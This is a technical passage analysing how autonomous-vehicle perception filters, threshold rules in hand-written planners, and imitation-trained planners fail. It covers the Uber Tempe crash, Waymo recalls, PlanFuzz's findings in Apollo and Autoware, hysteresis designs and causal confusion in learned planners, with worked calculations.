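$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma}{\Delta t}\sqrt{\frac{12}{N(N^2-1)}}$$

If positions are measured with an error of 5 cm at ten frames a second, two frames give the speed to within 0.71 m/s, which is half of walking pace. Five frames reduce the error to 0.16 m/s. A predictor that waits for five frames therefore avoids reacting to people who only appear to move, but it has no speed estimate for an object whose track has just started.

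In the earlier example, the pedestrian is 4 m from the vehicle's path and walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. Her distance from the path after $t$ seconds is $4 - 1.4t$ metres, which reaches zero after 2.9 s, just as the vehicle arrives, so the software predicts a conflict and brakes. If the detector's label for her changes from "pedestrian" to "bicycle" and the software discards her track history along with the old label, it can no longer estimate her speed. It then treats her as stationary, predicts that she will stay 4 m from the path, and drives on, although neither she nor the vehicle has changed course.

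The risk depends on how often the label changes. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 22.5 m to stop, which leaves 6.1 m, or 0.6 s, to spare. The fifth frame arrives 0.4 s after the label changes, so the vehicle can still stop in time. If the label changes again just before that frame, the delay grows to about 0.8 s and the vehicle can no longer stop before her path. If the label changes at least every 0.4 s, the system keeps treating her as stationary until she is in the way. In some of the classifier tests described earlier, turning an object by about ten degrees was enough to change its label.

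### What investigators established in Tempe

The NTSB's record of the Uber crash describes a more complicated form of this failure. The software repeatedly changed the woman's label and erased her tracking history each time. It first lost her history 0.4 seconds after radar first detected her and estimated a speed, when lidar took over and the software treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine.

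The software also assigned each class a typical goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, this was normally to continue along the lane. Whenever one of these labels lasted long enough for a history to form, the software predicted that the woman would travel along the adjacent lane. After a change of label, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. Neither prediction put her in the SUV's path. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and ignored them unless they were directly in the way.

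Even a correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use only their observed speed to predict that they would cross, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, so someone whose label switched between "pedestrian" and "other" would still have been a problem.

NTSB investigators established this sequence from recorded vehicle data, making it the best-documented filter failure in this section. However, they determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. They listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor, and found separately that the company had not managed the risk from its software's known limitations.

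Uber then changed the filters. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It no longer waited a second before braking in an emergency, and it braked even if it could only soften the impact. Uber also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase from 5 to 20 m/s³. Braking at up to 7 m/s² under the new limit, without the delay, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 23 mph, even if the software had still recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

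In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the collision. That version contained several changes, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the track history. Volvo also simulated its factory system, which Uber had switched off. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

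### Class weights and the utility pole

A planner may keep an object on its list and still give it too little weight. Driving over a plastic bag does almost no harm, while swerving to avoid one can cause a crash, so it makes sense to weight objects by the damage that hitting them would do. Suppose the weights are 50 for a pole and 0.1 for a bag, and the planner avoids an object if the expected damage from hitting it exceeds 1, the expected damage from an abrupt manoeuvre. If perception assigns a probability of 2% to "pole" and 98% to "bag", the expected damage from hitting the object is 1.1 and the vehicle avoids it. At 1% and 99%, the expected damage is 0.6 and the vehicle drives on.

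The judgement flips when the probability of a pole reaches about 1.8%, which a change of lighting or viewing angle could easily produce. A planner that uses only the most likely class is less sensitive but more dangerous, because it treats the object as a bag until the probability of a pole passes 50%.

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo vehicle without passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), its filing with NHTSA, the company gave four conditions that together made such a collision possible:

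- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface;
- the perception system gave it a low damage score;
- it was in the vehicle's intended path;
- there was no other object near it that the vehicle would avoid.

Under the last condition, a bin beside the pole could have prevented the collision, and removing the bin could have restored the danger. Someone who tested relevance by removing objects would probably have found the bin relevant and the pole irrelevant. The intended path matters in the same way, because a pole that the vehicle passes safely every day becomes an obstacle when the vehicle pulls over a little further than usual.

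Waymo updated the software and the map for all 672 affected vehicles by 6 June 2024. The map update added hard edges near poles, so the vehicles no longer relied on the damage score alone to avoid the poles. The four conditions are the company's account, not an independent finding. The filing lists the cause as "not reported", so it is unknown why the perception system gave a wooden pole a low score.

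### Gates and chains

The next year's recall is harder to attribute to a particular filter. On 13 May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo that covered collisions with gates and chains. It identified seven such collisions, and Waymo later reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None caused injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, attributes the collisions either to how the software detected the barrier or to how it responded, but does not give the number in each group.

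Both explanations are physically plausible. A chain 1 cm thick is hard for lidar to detect. If the scan lines are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 7 cm apart at a distance of 20 m, so a taut, level chain can hang between two of them. A chain that sags by 7 cm must cross at least one line, but may still return too few points to pass a cut-off. A gate is large enough to detect, but it blocks the road only when closed. A filter that gives gates a low weight because most of them stand open would misjudge one that had swung 90 degrees shut. These are inferences, and the filing does not confirm either.

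Waymo fixed the problem with a software release that it installed across the fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. The company says the release made such collisions much less likely. The final reported collision happened during the installation period, so it doesn't show whether the new software failed.

### The recalls of late 2025 and 2026

A Waymo vehicle lost an officer's instruction to stop before a collision on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news item that describes the company's filing, the vehicle stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it by hand. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, and the vehicle rolled forward into another vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

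This looks like a track reset, in which the software lost the command to stop when it lost track of the person who gave it. That is an inference from the sequence of events, since the published accounts don't describe the software's internal state. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, confirms that something temporarily obstructed the officer and gives 6 November 2026 as the date the software update was completed.

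Waymo vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus also sometimes proceeded while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, as the company acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The fleet had received a remedy by November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the known incidents had occurred after the remedy date. It is therefore uncertain whether Waymo had found the right cause.

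Closed motorway lanes have been the most persistent problem. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second fault would be a weighting error, in which a vehicle avoids one hazard by driving into a worse one. Cones are also difficult for any filter that considers objects one at a time, because the row as a whole closes the lane and the gaps between cones can be wide enough for a car.

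The remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority and made the vehicle slow down if it detected that it might be in one. All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California barred the vehicles from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November the company was still working on a permanent remedy. The new incidents show that the earlier changes were insufficient, but not that they had no effect, since the number of freeway trips is unknown.

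### What weaker filters cost

Braking for ghosts endangers the people behind the vehicle, which weighs against discarding less to prevent these failures. Suppose a car is 20 m behind the ego vehicle, both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react. If the ego vehicle brakes at 7 m/s² for one second because of a ghost and then holds its speed, the driver behind can brake at a moderate 4 m/s² and stay at least 7 m away. If the false braking lasts two seconds, the cars collide even if the driver behind brakes at 7 m/s².

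The official evidence from Uber's programme is less clear than this calculation. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, not counting Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test vehicle. Unnecessary braking could explain some of these, but so could inattention by the drivers behind, and the NTSB report does not separate the two. The 37 also include the opposite kind of failure, in which a test vehicle hit a bollard that stood in the bicycle lane but was bent partly into the vehicle's lane.

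After Uber stopped withholding emergency braking, it told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. This suggests that the one-second delay was unnecessary in easy conditions, but it is weak evidence about a fleet at motorway speed. By the date of the NTSB's report, Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where there are fewer situations to misjudge and more time to correct a mistake.

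A vehicle can slow down slightly for a doubtful object while it collects more frames, instead of ignoring the object or braking hard. Waymo's software did this for possible construction zones after June 2026. In the pedestrian example, slowing from 10 to 8 m/s shortens the stopping distance from 22.5 m to 16 m, with little risk to the car behind.

A vehicle that responds mildly to a possible hazard must respond strongly when the hazard is real. Waymo disclosed in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its vehicles might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. According to NHTSA, they could then drive into the water and lose control. While it developed a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, which made its vehicles less likely to have to decide whether to stop for floodwater.

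## Thresholds in hand-written planning rules

A planner's judgement can flip even when its object list is correct. Many planners follow hand-written rules, which usually compare a measurement with a threshold to produce a yes or a no. *Safer Than Perception*, by Fränzle and Hein, gives the example of a vehicle using the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The rule divides the road into grid cells and forbids the manoeuvre if a motorcycle is in the oncoming lane within the next 60 cells, so a motorcycle 61 cells away has no effect.

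### Why every rule has a jump

Suppose a planner can only choose "go" or "stop", and it drives past a parked car that leaves plenty of room but stops for one that blocks the lane. If someone slowly slides the car from the first position to the second, an arbitrarily small movement must change the decision somewhere along the way. This is true of any such planner, hand-written or trained, unless it makes the same decision in every scene.

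If a rule's threshold is a clearance of $c$, a scene with clearance $x$ has a margin of $|x-c|$, which shrinks to zero as $x$ approaches $c$. Engineers therefore cannot guarantee a minimum margin for every scene. They can only choose the clearance at which the rule's answer changes, and they should choose one where both answers are safe.

A threshold in a planning rule is harmless if both decisions are safe near it, as can happen when a traffic light turns amber. A vehicle that drives at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), reacts in 1 s and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 38.5 m to stop. If the amber light lasts 3 s, the vehicle can travel 42 m before the light turns red. Between 38.5 m and 42 m from the stop line, it can either stop in time or cross the line before red. A rule that brakes at 40 m or more and continues at shorter distances is therefore safe, even though a few centimetres can change its decision.

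If the amber light lasts only 2.5 s, the vehicle can travel 35 m before red. Between 35 m and 38.5 m from the line, it can neither stop in time nor reach the line before red, and no choice of threshold solves the problem. Lowering the approach speed to 10 m/s solves it, because the vehicle then needs 22.5 m to stop and can travel 25 m during the amber light. Between those two distances, it can again either stop or continue safely.

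### Buridan's principle

Even when both answers are safe, the vehicle has to choose one in time. Lamport (1984) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical system can be guaranteed to do this. The name comes from the puzzle of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally distant bales of hay.

The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and $A_t(x)$ is the ass's position at time $t$ if it starts at $x$. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so $A_t(0)=0$ and $A_t(1)=1$. If the laws of physics make $A_t(x)$ a continuous function of $x$, it must take every value between 0 and 1. So at any time $t$, there are starting points from which the ass has not yet reached either bale. In general, choosing between separate options based on a continuous input can take longer than any fixed limit.

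Lamport applies the argument to a driver at a railway crossing without a barrier. The driver crosses if the car arrives long before the train and waits if it arrives after the train. By continuity, some arrival times in between leave the car on the track when the train comes. The range of these times may be extremely small, and Lamport leaves open whether it has ever caused a real accident.

A rule such as "stop if undecided" does not help, because the driver must then decide whether they are undecided. Random noise does not help either, because it is as likely to push the car into the dangerous range as out of it. Extra time does help. In well-designed electronic circuits, the chance of still being undecided falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a short delay can make it negligible.

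Software compares two stored numbers in a fixed time, so each of a planner's decisions arrives on time. But a planner typically decides again about ten times a second, and near a threshold, small measurement errors can produce "go", "stop" and "go" in quick succession. The vehicle as a whole can still behave like Lamport's hesitant driver, who keeps switching between the brake and the accelerator.

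### Two boxes beside an empty lane

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) examined a threshold rule in Baidu's Apollo 5.0 that could give the wrong answer about whether a lane was wide enough. The rule adds a 0.4 m buffer to the near side of every stationary object and subtracts from the lane's width any part of a buffer that reaches into the lane. If the remaining width is less than 2.11 m, the width of the vehicle with its mirrors, the planner treats the lane as blocked.

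For one object on each side, both outside the lane, the usable width is

$$W = w - \max(0,\; b-g_1) - \max(0,\; b-g_2)$$

where $w$ is the width of the lane, $b$ is the buffer, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the distances from the objects to the edges of the lane. Wan and colleagues give 2.7 m as the minimum lane width in urban areas, which leads to the following results.

| Cardboard boxes outside the lane | Usable width | Judgement |
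|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70 m | free |
| One, touching the edge of the lane | 2.30 m | free |
| Two, each 11 cm from the edge | 2.12 m | free |
| Two, each 10 cm from the edge | 2.10 m | blocked |
| Two, each touching the edge | 1.90 m | blocked |

A single box outside the lane can never block it, but two boxes do if their distances from the lane's edges add up to less than 21 cm. As with the two slow cars in the deletion tests, neither box has an effect without the other.

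At 10 cm, the boxes are 2.90 m apart. A vehicle in the middle of the lane would have 39.5 cm of clearance on each side, half a centimetre less than the buffer. On a single-lane road, the planner still stops the vehicle and keeps it there. The lane is empty, and a human driver would continue, perhaps a little more slowly, so the correct judgement is "go" on both sides of the threshold.

The jump is unavoidable, but its position and the permanent stop that follows are faults. A simple calculation would have exposed the fault. Objects outside a lane cannot block it if the lane is at least 2.11 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.91 m wide, but the rule also applied to narrower lanes. The buffer was the same at every speed, although a slow vehicle needs less clearance.

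Autoware, the other system in the study, used a buffer of 1.2 m, so the same fault affected wider roads. In a simulation, it stopped about 10 m before two boxes that were clearly off the road and was still there 30 minutes later. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car by hand along a lane marked out in a car park, past a box and a rubbish bin. They fed the recorded lidar data to Autoware, and its planner produced a stop decision in every frame.

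Two further rules in Apollo had thresholds that were too wide. One applied at junctions with stop signs on all sides, where vehicles proceed in the order in which they arrive. Apollo kept a list of the road users that had arrived first, including bicycles up to 5 m from the centre of a lane. The list could therefore include a bicycle parked off the road, and the vehicle could wait indefinitely for it to leave.

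When changing lanes, Apollo treated the new lane as occupied if a nearby vehicle came within 2.5 m of its centre. Suppose the lanes are 3.6 m wide and a car 2.11 m wide follows closely in the middle of the ego vehicle's lane. The car's nearer side is 2.545 m from the centre of the new lane. If the car drifts 5 cm towards the new lane, the planner gives up the lane change, although the new lane is still empty.

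### How PlanFuzz found the faults

Wan and colleagues found the faults with PlanFuzz, a tool that automatically generates scenes and searches for ones in which a planner is too cautious. Stopping is sometimes correct, for example when a box is in the middle of the lane, so the tool needs a standard of correct behaviour. It uses planning invariants, each of which specifies a driving situation, limits on the objects the tool may add, and what the planner must keep doing while the objects stay within those limits.

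On a single-lane road, for example, added boxes must lie completely outside the lane. Added vehicles must follow the ego vehicle or use the opposite lane, and pedestrians must be off the road and not moving towards it. If these conditions hold, the ego vehicle must keep driving. Such an invariant is a metamorphic relation, because the decision must stay the same when certain objects are added.

PlanFuzz places objects at random and then corrects any that break a limit. If a new box lands in the lane, PlanFuzz moves it to the nearest permitted position. If a later change pushes an existing box into the lane, PlanFuzz moves it to the other side of the lane. The scenes therefore remain valid but vary widely.

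The planner's output gives the search little guidance because it is "drive" in nearly every scene. PlanFuzz therefore reads the values inside the program and measures the margin by which the deciding comparison falls short of changing the output. In the lane example, this margin is the usable width minus 2.11 m. Boxes 30 cm outside the lane leave a margin of 39 cm, and boxes 20 cm outside it leave 19 cm. The planner drives on in both scenes, but the second is closer to a changed decision, so the tool keeps it and varies it further. PlanFuzz also takes into account earlier comparisons in the program that influence the final one.

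Wan and colleagues tested three planners (Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware), covering eight driving situations in total. They found nine faults, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. They tested Autoware only in lane following, so its smaller number of faults does not mean that it was safer. Eight faults could keep the vehicle from reaching its destination, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop. They attribute eight of the nine to overcautious thresholds or logic, and one to a probable programming error.

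The researchers removed parts of PlanFuzz one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They ran each version ten times for up to 24 hours from the same starting scenes.

| Version of the tool | Average time to find a fault | Time to find the lane-width fault |
|---|---|---|
| Complete PlanFuzz | 46 s | 165 s |
| Random search instead of the distance measure | 208 s | 1,278 s |
| No correction of objects that break the limits | 165 s | 276 s |
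| General-purpose test generator | none found in 24 hours | not found |

Much of the benefit of the distance measure comes from the lane-width fault, which requires two objects to be in the right places at once. Random search seldom produces that arrangement. Without that fault, the complete tool averages 32 s and random search averages 74 s. The comparison also favours PlanFuzz because the starting scenes were ones from which it had already found the faults.

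Wan and colleagues checked the results by hand and report no false alarms, but that result depends on accepting their invariants. One requires the vehicle to pass a junction with traffic lights even if a pedestrian is standing beside the road, though some engineers might prefer it to slow down. An added box can be up to 2 m high, tall enough to hide a child, which could also justify a lower speed. Neither the pedestrian nor the box justifies waiting forever. The invariants also test only for excessive caution, not excessive risk.

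### Whether the faults remain

The faults in Apollo 5.0 were also present in version 6.0, the latest at the time of the study. It is unclear whether Baidu removed them later. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested version 7.0 in *SafePlanner*, but with only one other vehicle in each scene, so their tests could not have triggered a fault that needs two objects.

Apollo 7.0 had another threshold of the same kind. It allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were no further apart than the average width of the lanes plus 0.3 m. For lanes 3.5 m wide, the limit was 3.8 m. At one place on the map the centres were 3.88 m apart, so the planner rejected the lane change without issuing a warning, and the vehicle could not reach its destination.

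Kim and colleagues found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour in 20,635 tests and traced them to 15 causes. They patched four of the causes and saw no side effects. The four they list as fixable all involve configuration errors, which is how they classify the lane-change limit. A badly chosen number is easier to correct than a missing response, but the new number must also be safe in other scenes.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

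The simplest fix for the lane-width fault is a smaller buffer. Wan and colleagues warn that the existing value may have been carefully tuned, so reducing it could cause collisions. They suggest buffers that shrink as the vehicle slows down, but did not test any.

Suppose the vehicle needs 15 cm of clearance on each side when it is barely moving, plus 2.5 cm for every metre per second. At 10 m/s, this gives the original buffer of 40 cm. If the gap between two objects is $G$ metres wide, the highest speed at which a vehicle 2.11 m wide may pass is

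$$v = 20\,(G - 2.41)\ \text{m/s}$$

up to a limit of 10 m/s. When the boxes are 10 cm outside the lane, the gap is 2.90 m and the vehicle slows from 10 to 9.8 m/s instead of stopping. When they touch the lane's edges, it slows to 5.8 m/s. One centimetre of gap changes the speed by 0.2 m/s, and the speed reaches zero only when the gap is 2.41 m. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a graded response can replace a sudden stop with a small change in speed.

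The planner has to calculate this speed before reaching the gap. If it checks only whether the gap is wide enough for its current speed, the gap is too narrow at 10 m/s, so it brakes. Just below 9.8 m/s the gap is wide enough, so the planner accelerates and then has to brake again. A poorly designed graded rule can therefore cause the flicker it is meant to prevent.

Lamport describes a similar solution for a driver who has to pass a tree in the middle of the road. If the driver slows down more the closer the car's path comes to the tree, the car stops before hitting it. The driver still has to choose a side and may take a long time to do so, but the delay is no longer dangerous.

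A graded response works only if the intermediate actions are safe too. Driving past a box at half speed is reasonable, but stopping halfway across a railway line is worse than either waiting or crossing. The response must also be strong enough. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, Apollo reliably detected a stopped vehicle about 20 m ahead and needed about 6.5 m to stop at full braking. It hit the vehicle anyway, because the part of the planner that smooths the ride prevented it from braking that hard.

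*Parallel obstacle buffer system for path planning* (Zhu, 2023), a Baidu patent, replaces a single fixed buffer with a range of buffers between a minimum and a maximum. A planner could also set a speed limit for each buffer, so that the vehicle passes an obstacle slowly when only the smallest buffer fits.

Fränzle and Hein instead rewrite the rule to tolerate perception errors. Suppose an obstacle fills five grid cells and the detector has a two-thirds chance of detecting it in each cell. A rule that triggers when at least one cell is reported as occupied will trigger for the obstacle 99.6% of the time. But if the rule checks ten cells and each has a 1% chance of a false report, it will also trigger on an empty road 9.6% of the time.

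Real obstacles of this size always fill several cells, so the rule can require two. This doesn't change its answers when perception is perfect. With the imperfect detector, it reduces false responses to 0.4% and lowers the detection rate only to 95.5%. These figures, like the earlier ones for confirmation over several frames, assume that errors are independent, but a parked van can hide all five cells at once. The rewritten rule makes flips caused by detection errors rarer but does not correct a badly placed threshold.

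### Two thresholds and a memory

Engineers can also stop flicker with hysteresis, using one threshold to switch a decision on and another to switch it off. Another Baidu patent, *Dual Buffer System to Ensure a Stable Nudge for Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Zhu, 2022), applies this to passing an obstacle. The planner requires 70 cm of clearance if the obstacle is new or it last decided not to pass, but only 60 cm if it last decided to pass.

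A vehicle 2.11 m wide then needs a gap of 3.51 m to start passing between two obstacles, but only 3.31 m to continue. Suppose the gap is 3.40 m, each measurement has a random error of 5 cm, and the vehicle makes ten decisions a second. With a single threshold at 3.40 m, the decision would change about five times a second. With two thresholds, it would change about once every five seconds on average. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. The patent reports no measured benefit or use in vehicles.

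When the gap is between 3.31 m and 3.51 m, however, the decision depends on the vehicle's earlier decision as well as the object list. At 3.40 m, a vehicle that has already decided to pass continues, while one that sees the obstacles for the first time waits. The passing vehicle's decision changes if the gap shrinks by more than 9 cm, and the waiting vehicle's changes if it grows by 11 cm. A tester who shows the planner only still scenes will find the threshold for new obstacles and miss the other. To find both, the tester has to widen the gap slowly and then narrow it again.

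Both thresholds must be set at clearances where passing and waiting are both safe. If 60 cm is too little clearance, the planner's memory makes it persist with a dangerous decision. Hysteresis would not have helped with the two cardboard boxes either. The planner would have applied the larger buffer to them because they were new, and then kept that buffer because it had decided to stop.

The memory can also fail. In Zhu's design, the planner may treat a returning obstacle as the same one if it disappeared for only one or two decisions, but after a longer absence it treats the obstacle as new. Suppose one of the two obstacles disappears for longer than that while the vehicle is passing through the 3.40 m gap. When it returns, it requires 70 cm and the other still requires 60 cm, so the vehicle needs 3.41 m and the planner decides not to continue. Tracking history was also lost in Tempe, where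 the loss removed the evidence that the woman was moving.

Kim and colleagues found a fault in Apollo that can leave a vehicle stuck at a stop sign when the planning history is erased. Apollo stops at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the vehicle, and only its stop-sign rules can remove the wall. In one test, a failed lane change made the system calculate a new route, which erased the history. The front of the vehicle had just crossed the stop line, so the planner selected its rules for ordinary lane following, which could not remove the wall, and the vehicle never moved again. If the system had calculated the new route just before the front crossed the line, the planner would have selected the stop-sign rules and the vehicle could have driven on.

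## Learned planners that react to objects which should not matter

If a hand-written planner stops the vehicle by mistake, an engineer can find the comparison in the code that caused the stop and correct it. A learned planner has no such line to correct, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers in a neural network that training adjusts to fit recorded driving. The planner can learn to react to objects that have no physical bearing on the decision, and the usual training method encourages it to rely on them.

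### How imitation picks up the wrong cause

Most learned planners are trained to imitate recorded driving. Training adjusts the network's weights until its output for the recorded scenes matches what the driver did. Using any feature that predicts the driver's action lowers the training error, whether the feature caused the action or only accompanied it.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two networks that learn to brake from camera images. Only one network's images include the dashboard, where a lamp lights up when the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings well, but the one trained with the lamp in view learns to brake when the lamp is on, even though the lamp is an effect of braking and not a cause, and it then drives badly.

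Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. The lamp lights one frame after the braking starts and goes out one frame after it ends. A network that brakes whenever the lamp is lit differs from the driver in 2 of every 600 frames, an accuracy of 99.7%. When the network drives the car, it never brakes, because the lamp cannot light until the network has braked.

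This failure appears only in closed-loop testing, where the network's outputs drive the vehicle and so change its next inputs. Open-loop testing, which compares single outputs with recorded data, does not reveal it. De Haan and colleagues cite simulated driving tests by Wang and colleagues that show the same pattern. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one without them (an error score of 0.83 against 0.99). When the networks drove, the one given past positions covered little more than half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the distance is the stronger evidence.

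### Why the recordings cannot expose the error

Let $x$ be 1 if something blocks the lane and 0 otherwise, and let $z$ be 1 if there are traffic cones in the scene and 0 otherwise. If every recorded obstruction had cones and no clear lane did, then $x = z$ in every frame. A planner that computes $f(x,z)=x$ and one that computes $f(x,z)=z$ then give the same output on all the recordings, so they have the same error. Testing on held-out recordings can't distinguish them, since $x = z$ there too. The planners differ only in scenes where $x \neq z$, such as when cones are stacked on the pavement beside a clear lane.

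A common check is to sort the recordings by weather or location and look for features whose influence varies. Guo and colleagues point out that this check misses a spurious correlation that holds everywhere, because its influence, like that of a true cause, does not vary.

Real correlations are seldom perfect, but if cones and obstructions appear without each other in only one frame out of 10,000, a planner that relies on the wrong feature raises its error rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so training does little to correct it. Reliably exposing the error requires information from outside the recordings, such as a person's judgement, an edited scene or a physical calculation.

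### Deleting the road users that people marked as irrelevant

Roelofs and colleagues made the first large measurement of this problem. They had human labellers mark the causal agents, deleted the other 87% of road users, and compared the output of trajectory-prediction models before and after.

Each model predicts six possible paths for the ego vehicle. The score, minADE, is the displacement error between the recorded path and the closest of the six. If $m_i$ is the score in scene $i$ and $m_i'$ the score after the deletion, the sensitivity is

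$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i' - m_i|$$

For the six models tested, the average absolute change in minADE was between 0.07 and 0.23 m, or 25% to 38% of the original minADE. These figures count improvements as well as declines, so the net loss of accuracy was smaller. For MultiPath++, the most sensitive model in relative terms, the prediction improved in 43% of scenes and worsened in most of the others, so the average minADE rose only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 m.

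The changes also varied widely, from 0.1 m or less in most scenes to more than 1 m in a few, with some as large as 8 m. In one scene, some of the predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road after the deletion. In another, a model that had trained for too long predicted that the vehicle would slow down, although the road had become emptier.

| Road users deleted | Average absolute change in minADE |
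|---|---|
| All causal agents | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal agents | 0.131 m |
| All stationary road users | 0.089 m |
| As many non-causal agents as the scene has causal ones | 0.051 m |

The models can tell relevant road users from irrelevant ones, although the first two rows suggest they hardly can. In the last row, deleting causal road users has almost three times as much effect as deleting the same number of non-causal ones.

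### How far label error could explain the result

If the labellers missed many causal agents, the models may have been right to react. The table allows a rough estimate of how many they would have had to miss. Suppose the models ignore truly irrelevant road users, so that deleting "non-causal" ones has an effect only because some are mislabelled. Deleting agents labelled non-causal has 35% of the effect of deleting the same number labelled causal (0.051/0.145). If the effects of individual road users add up, 35% of those labelled non-causal would have to be causal. These mislabelled agents would be 30% of all road users in the scene. The labellers marked 13% as causal, so they would have missed 70% of the causal agents.

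The effects may instead partly cancel, because one deletion shifts the prediction to the left and another to the right. The combined effect of such random shifts grows with the square root of their number. The data fit this assumption better. There are about 6.7 times as many non-causal as causal agents, and deleting all the non-causal agents has 2.6 times the effect of deleting only as many of them as there are causal agents, which is about the square root of 6.7. On this assumption, only 12% of the agents labelled non-causal would have to be causal, but the labellers would still have missed 45% of the causal agents.

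Five people told to include every doubtful case are unlikely to have missed so many. They also judged 20 seconds of driving, while the predictions cover at most eight. Label error therefore probably explains part of the result but not most of it, and it certainly can't justify turning off a straight road.

Even with correct labels, deleting many road users at once can have the group effects mentioned at the start. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* simulated crowds of pedestrians, where the true effect of each deletion is known, and found that removing more than two individually irrelevant neighbours often changed a pedestrian's true path. Deleting 87% of the road users also leaves a scene unlike most of the training data, which Roelofs and colleagues list as a possible cause. The 0.051 m from the smaller deletion is therefore a better guide to the effect of small changes than the headline percentages.

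The simulated crowds also point to a different weakness, in how models judge pedestrians who do matter. When *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* deleted one pedestrian at a time, the six models' errors in estimating the effect were 7 to 23 times larger for relevant pedestrians than for irrelevant ones. The models tended to underestimate the effect of relevant pedestrians, especially when that effect came through somebody else. The comparison makes the models look better on irrelevant pedestrians than they are, because a model that ignored everybody would make no error on them. Still, it shows that a test that deletes only irrelevant road users would miss the errors on relevant ones.

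### Editing one set of roadworks

In the edited scenes described at the start, PlanT 2.0 swerved for roadworks in the opposite lane and drove towards a warning sign that had no cones with it. It also swerved when Gerstenecker and colleagues put the roadworks beside the road.

They trace this to the training data. PlanT 2.0 imitates a rule-based driver in the CARLA simulator, and the only static obstacles in its inputs came from construction sites of the same design. Cones therefore predicted a swerve as reliably as a blocked lane did (the case $x = z$ above), so the planner could fit the data without checking where the cones stood.

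These changes are too large to show how the planner would react if the roadworks moved by 20 cm. Moving an obstacle into the opposite lane shifts it by about 3.5 m, and removing the cones takes away several objects at once. Two further tests varied the scene gradually, but they turned or moved the ego vehicle instead of an object.

In the first of these tests, the ego vehicle was waiting behind an obstacle while oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass. The researchers turned the vehicle towards the opposite lane in steps. In all four scenes, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed when the angle reached about 10 to 15 degrees, although the traffic was still coming. The rule-based driver pulls out only when the road is free, so in the training data the road was always free when the vehicle was turned. The angle is an effect of the decision to pass, just as the brake lamp is an effect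 of braking. This failure matters because a planner needs to reconsider if the vehicle meets an oncoming car after it has started to pull out.

In the other test, a parked car pulled into the ego vehicle's lane. The planner correctly chose lower speeds as the distance between the cars shrank, but below 6 m it planned to drive at 36 km/h. In the training data, the ego vehicle was never that close when the parked car pulled out.

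PlanT 2.0 also shows how hard it is to remove a shortcut by withholding an input. Gerstenecker and colleagues left out the vehicle's own speed because including it led to causal confusion and worse driving, but the planner appears to have inferred its speed from the speed limit instead. When they raised the limit from 50 to 120 km/h in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian.

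PlanT 2.0 still scored 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of short simulated routes, slightly above the best earlier learned planner in the comparison. The examples come from one planner with perfect knowledge of the objects around it, and some of the faults may be specific to CARLA. But they show that a planner can score highly while reacting to objects that should not matter.

### Comparing influence with physics

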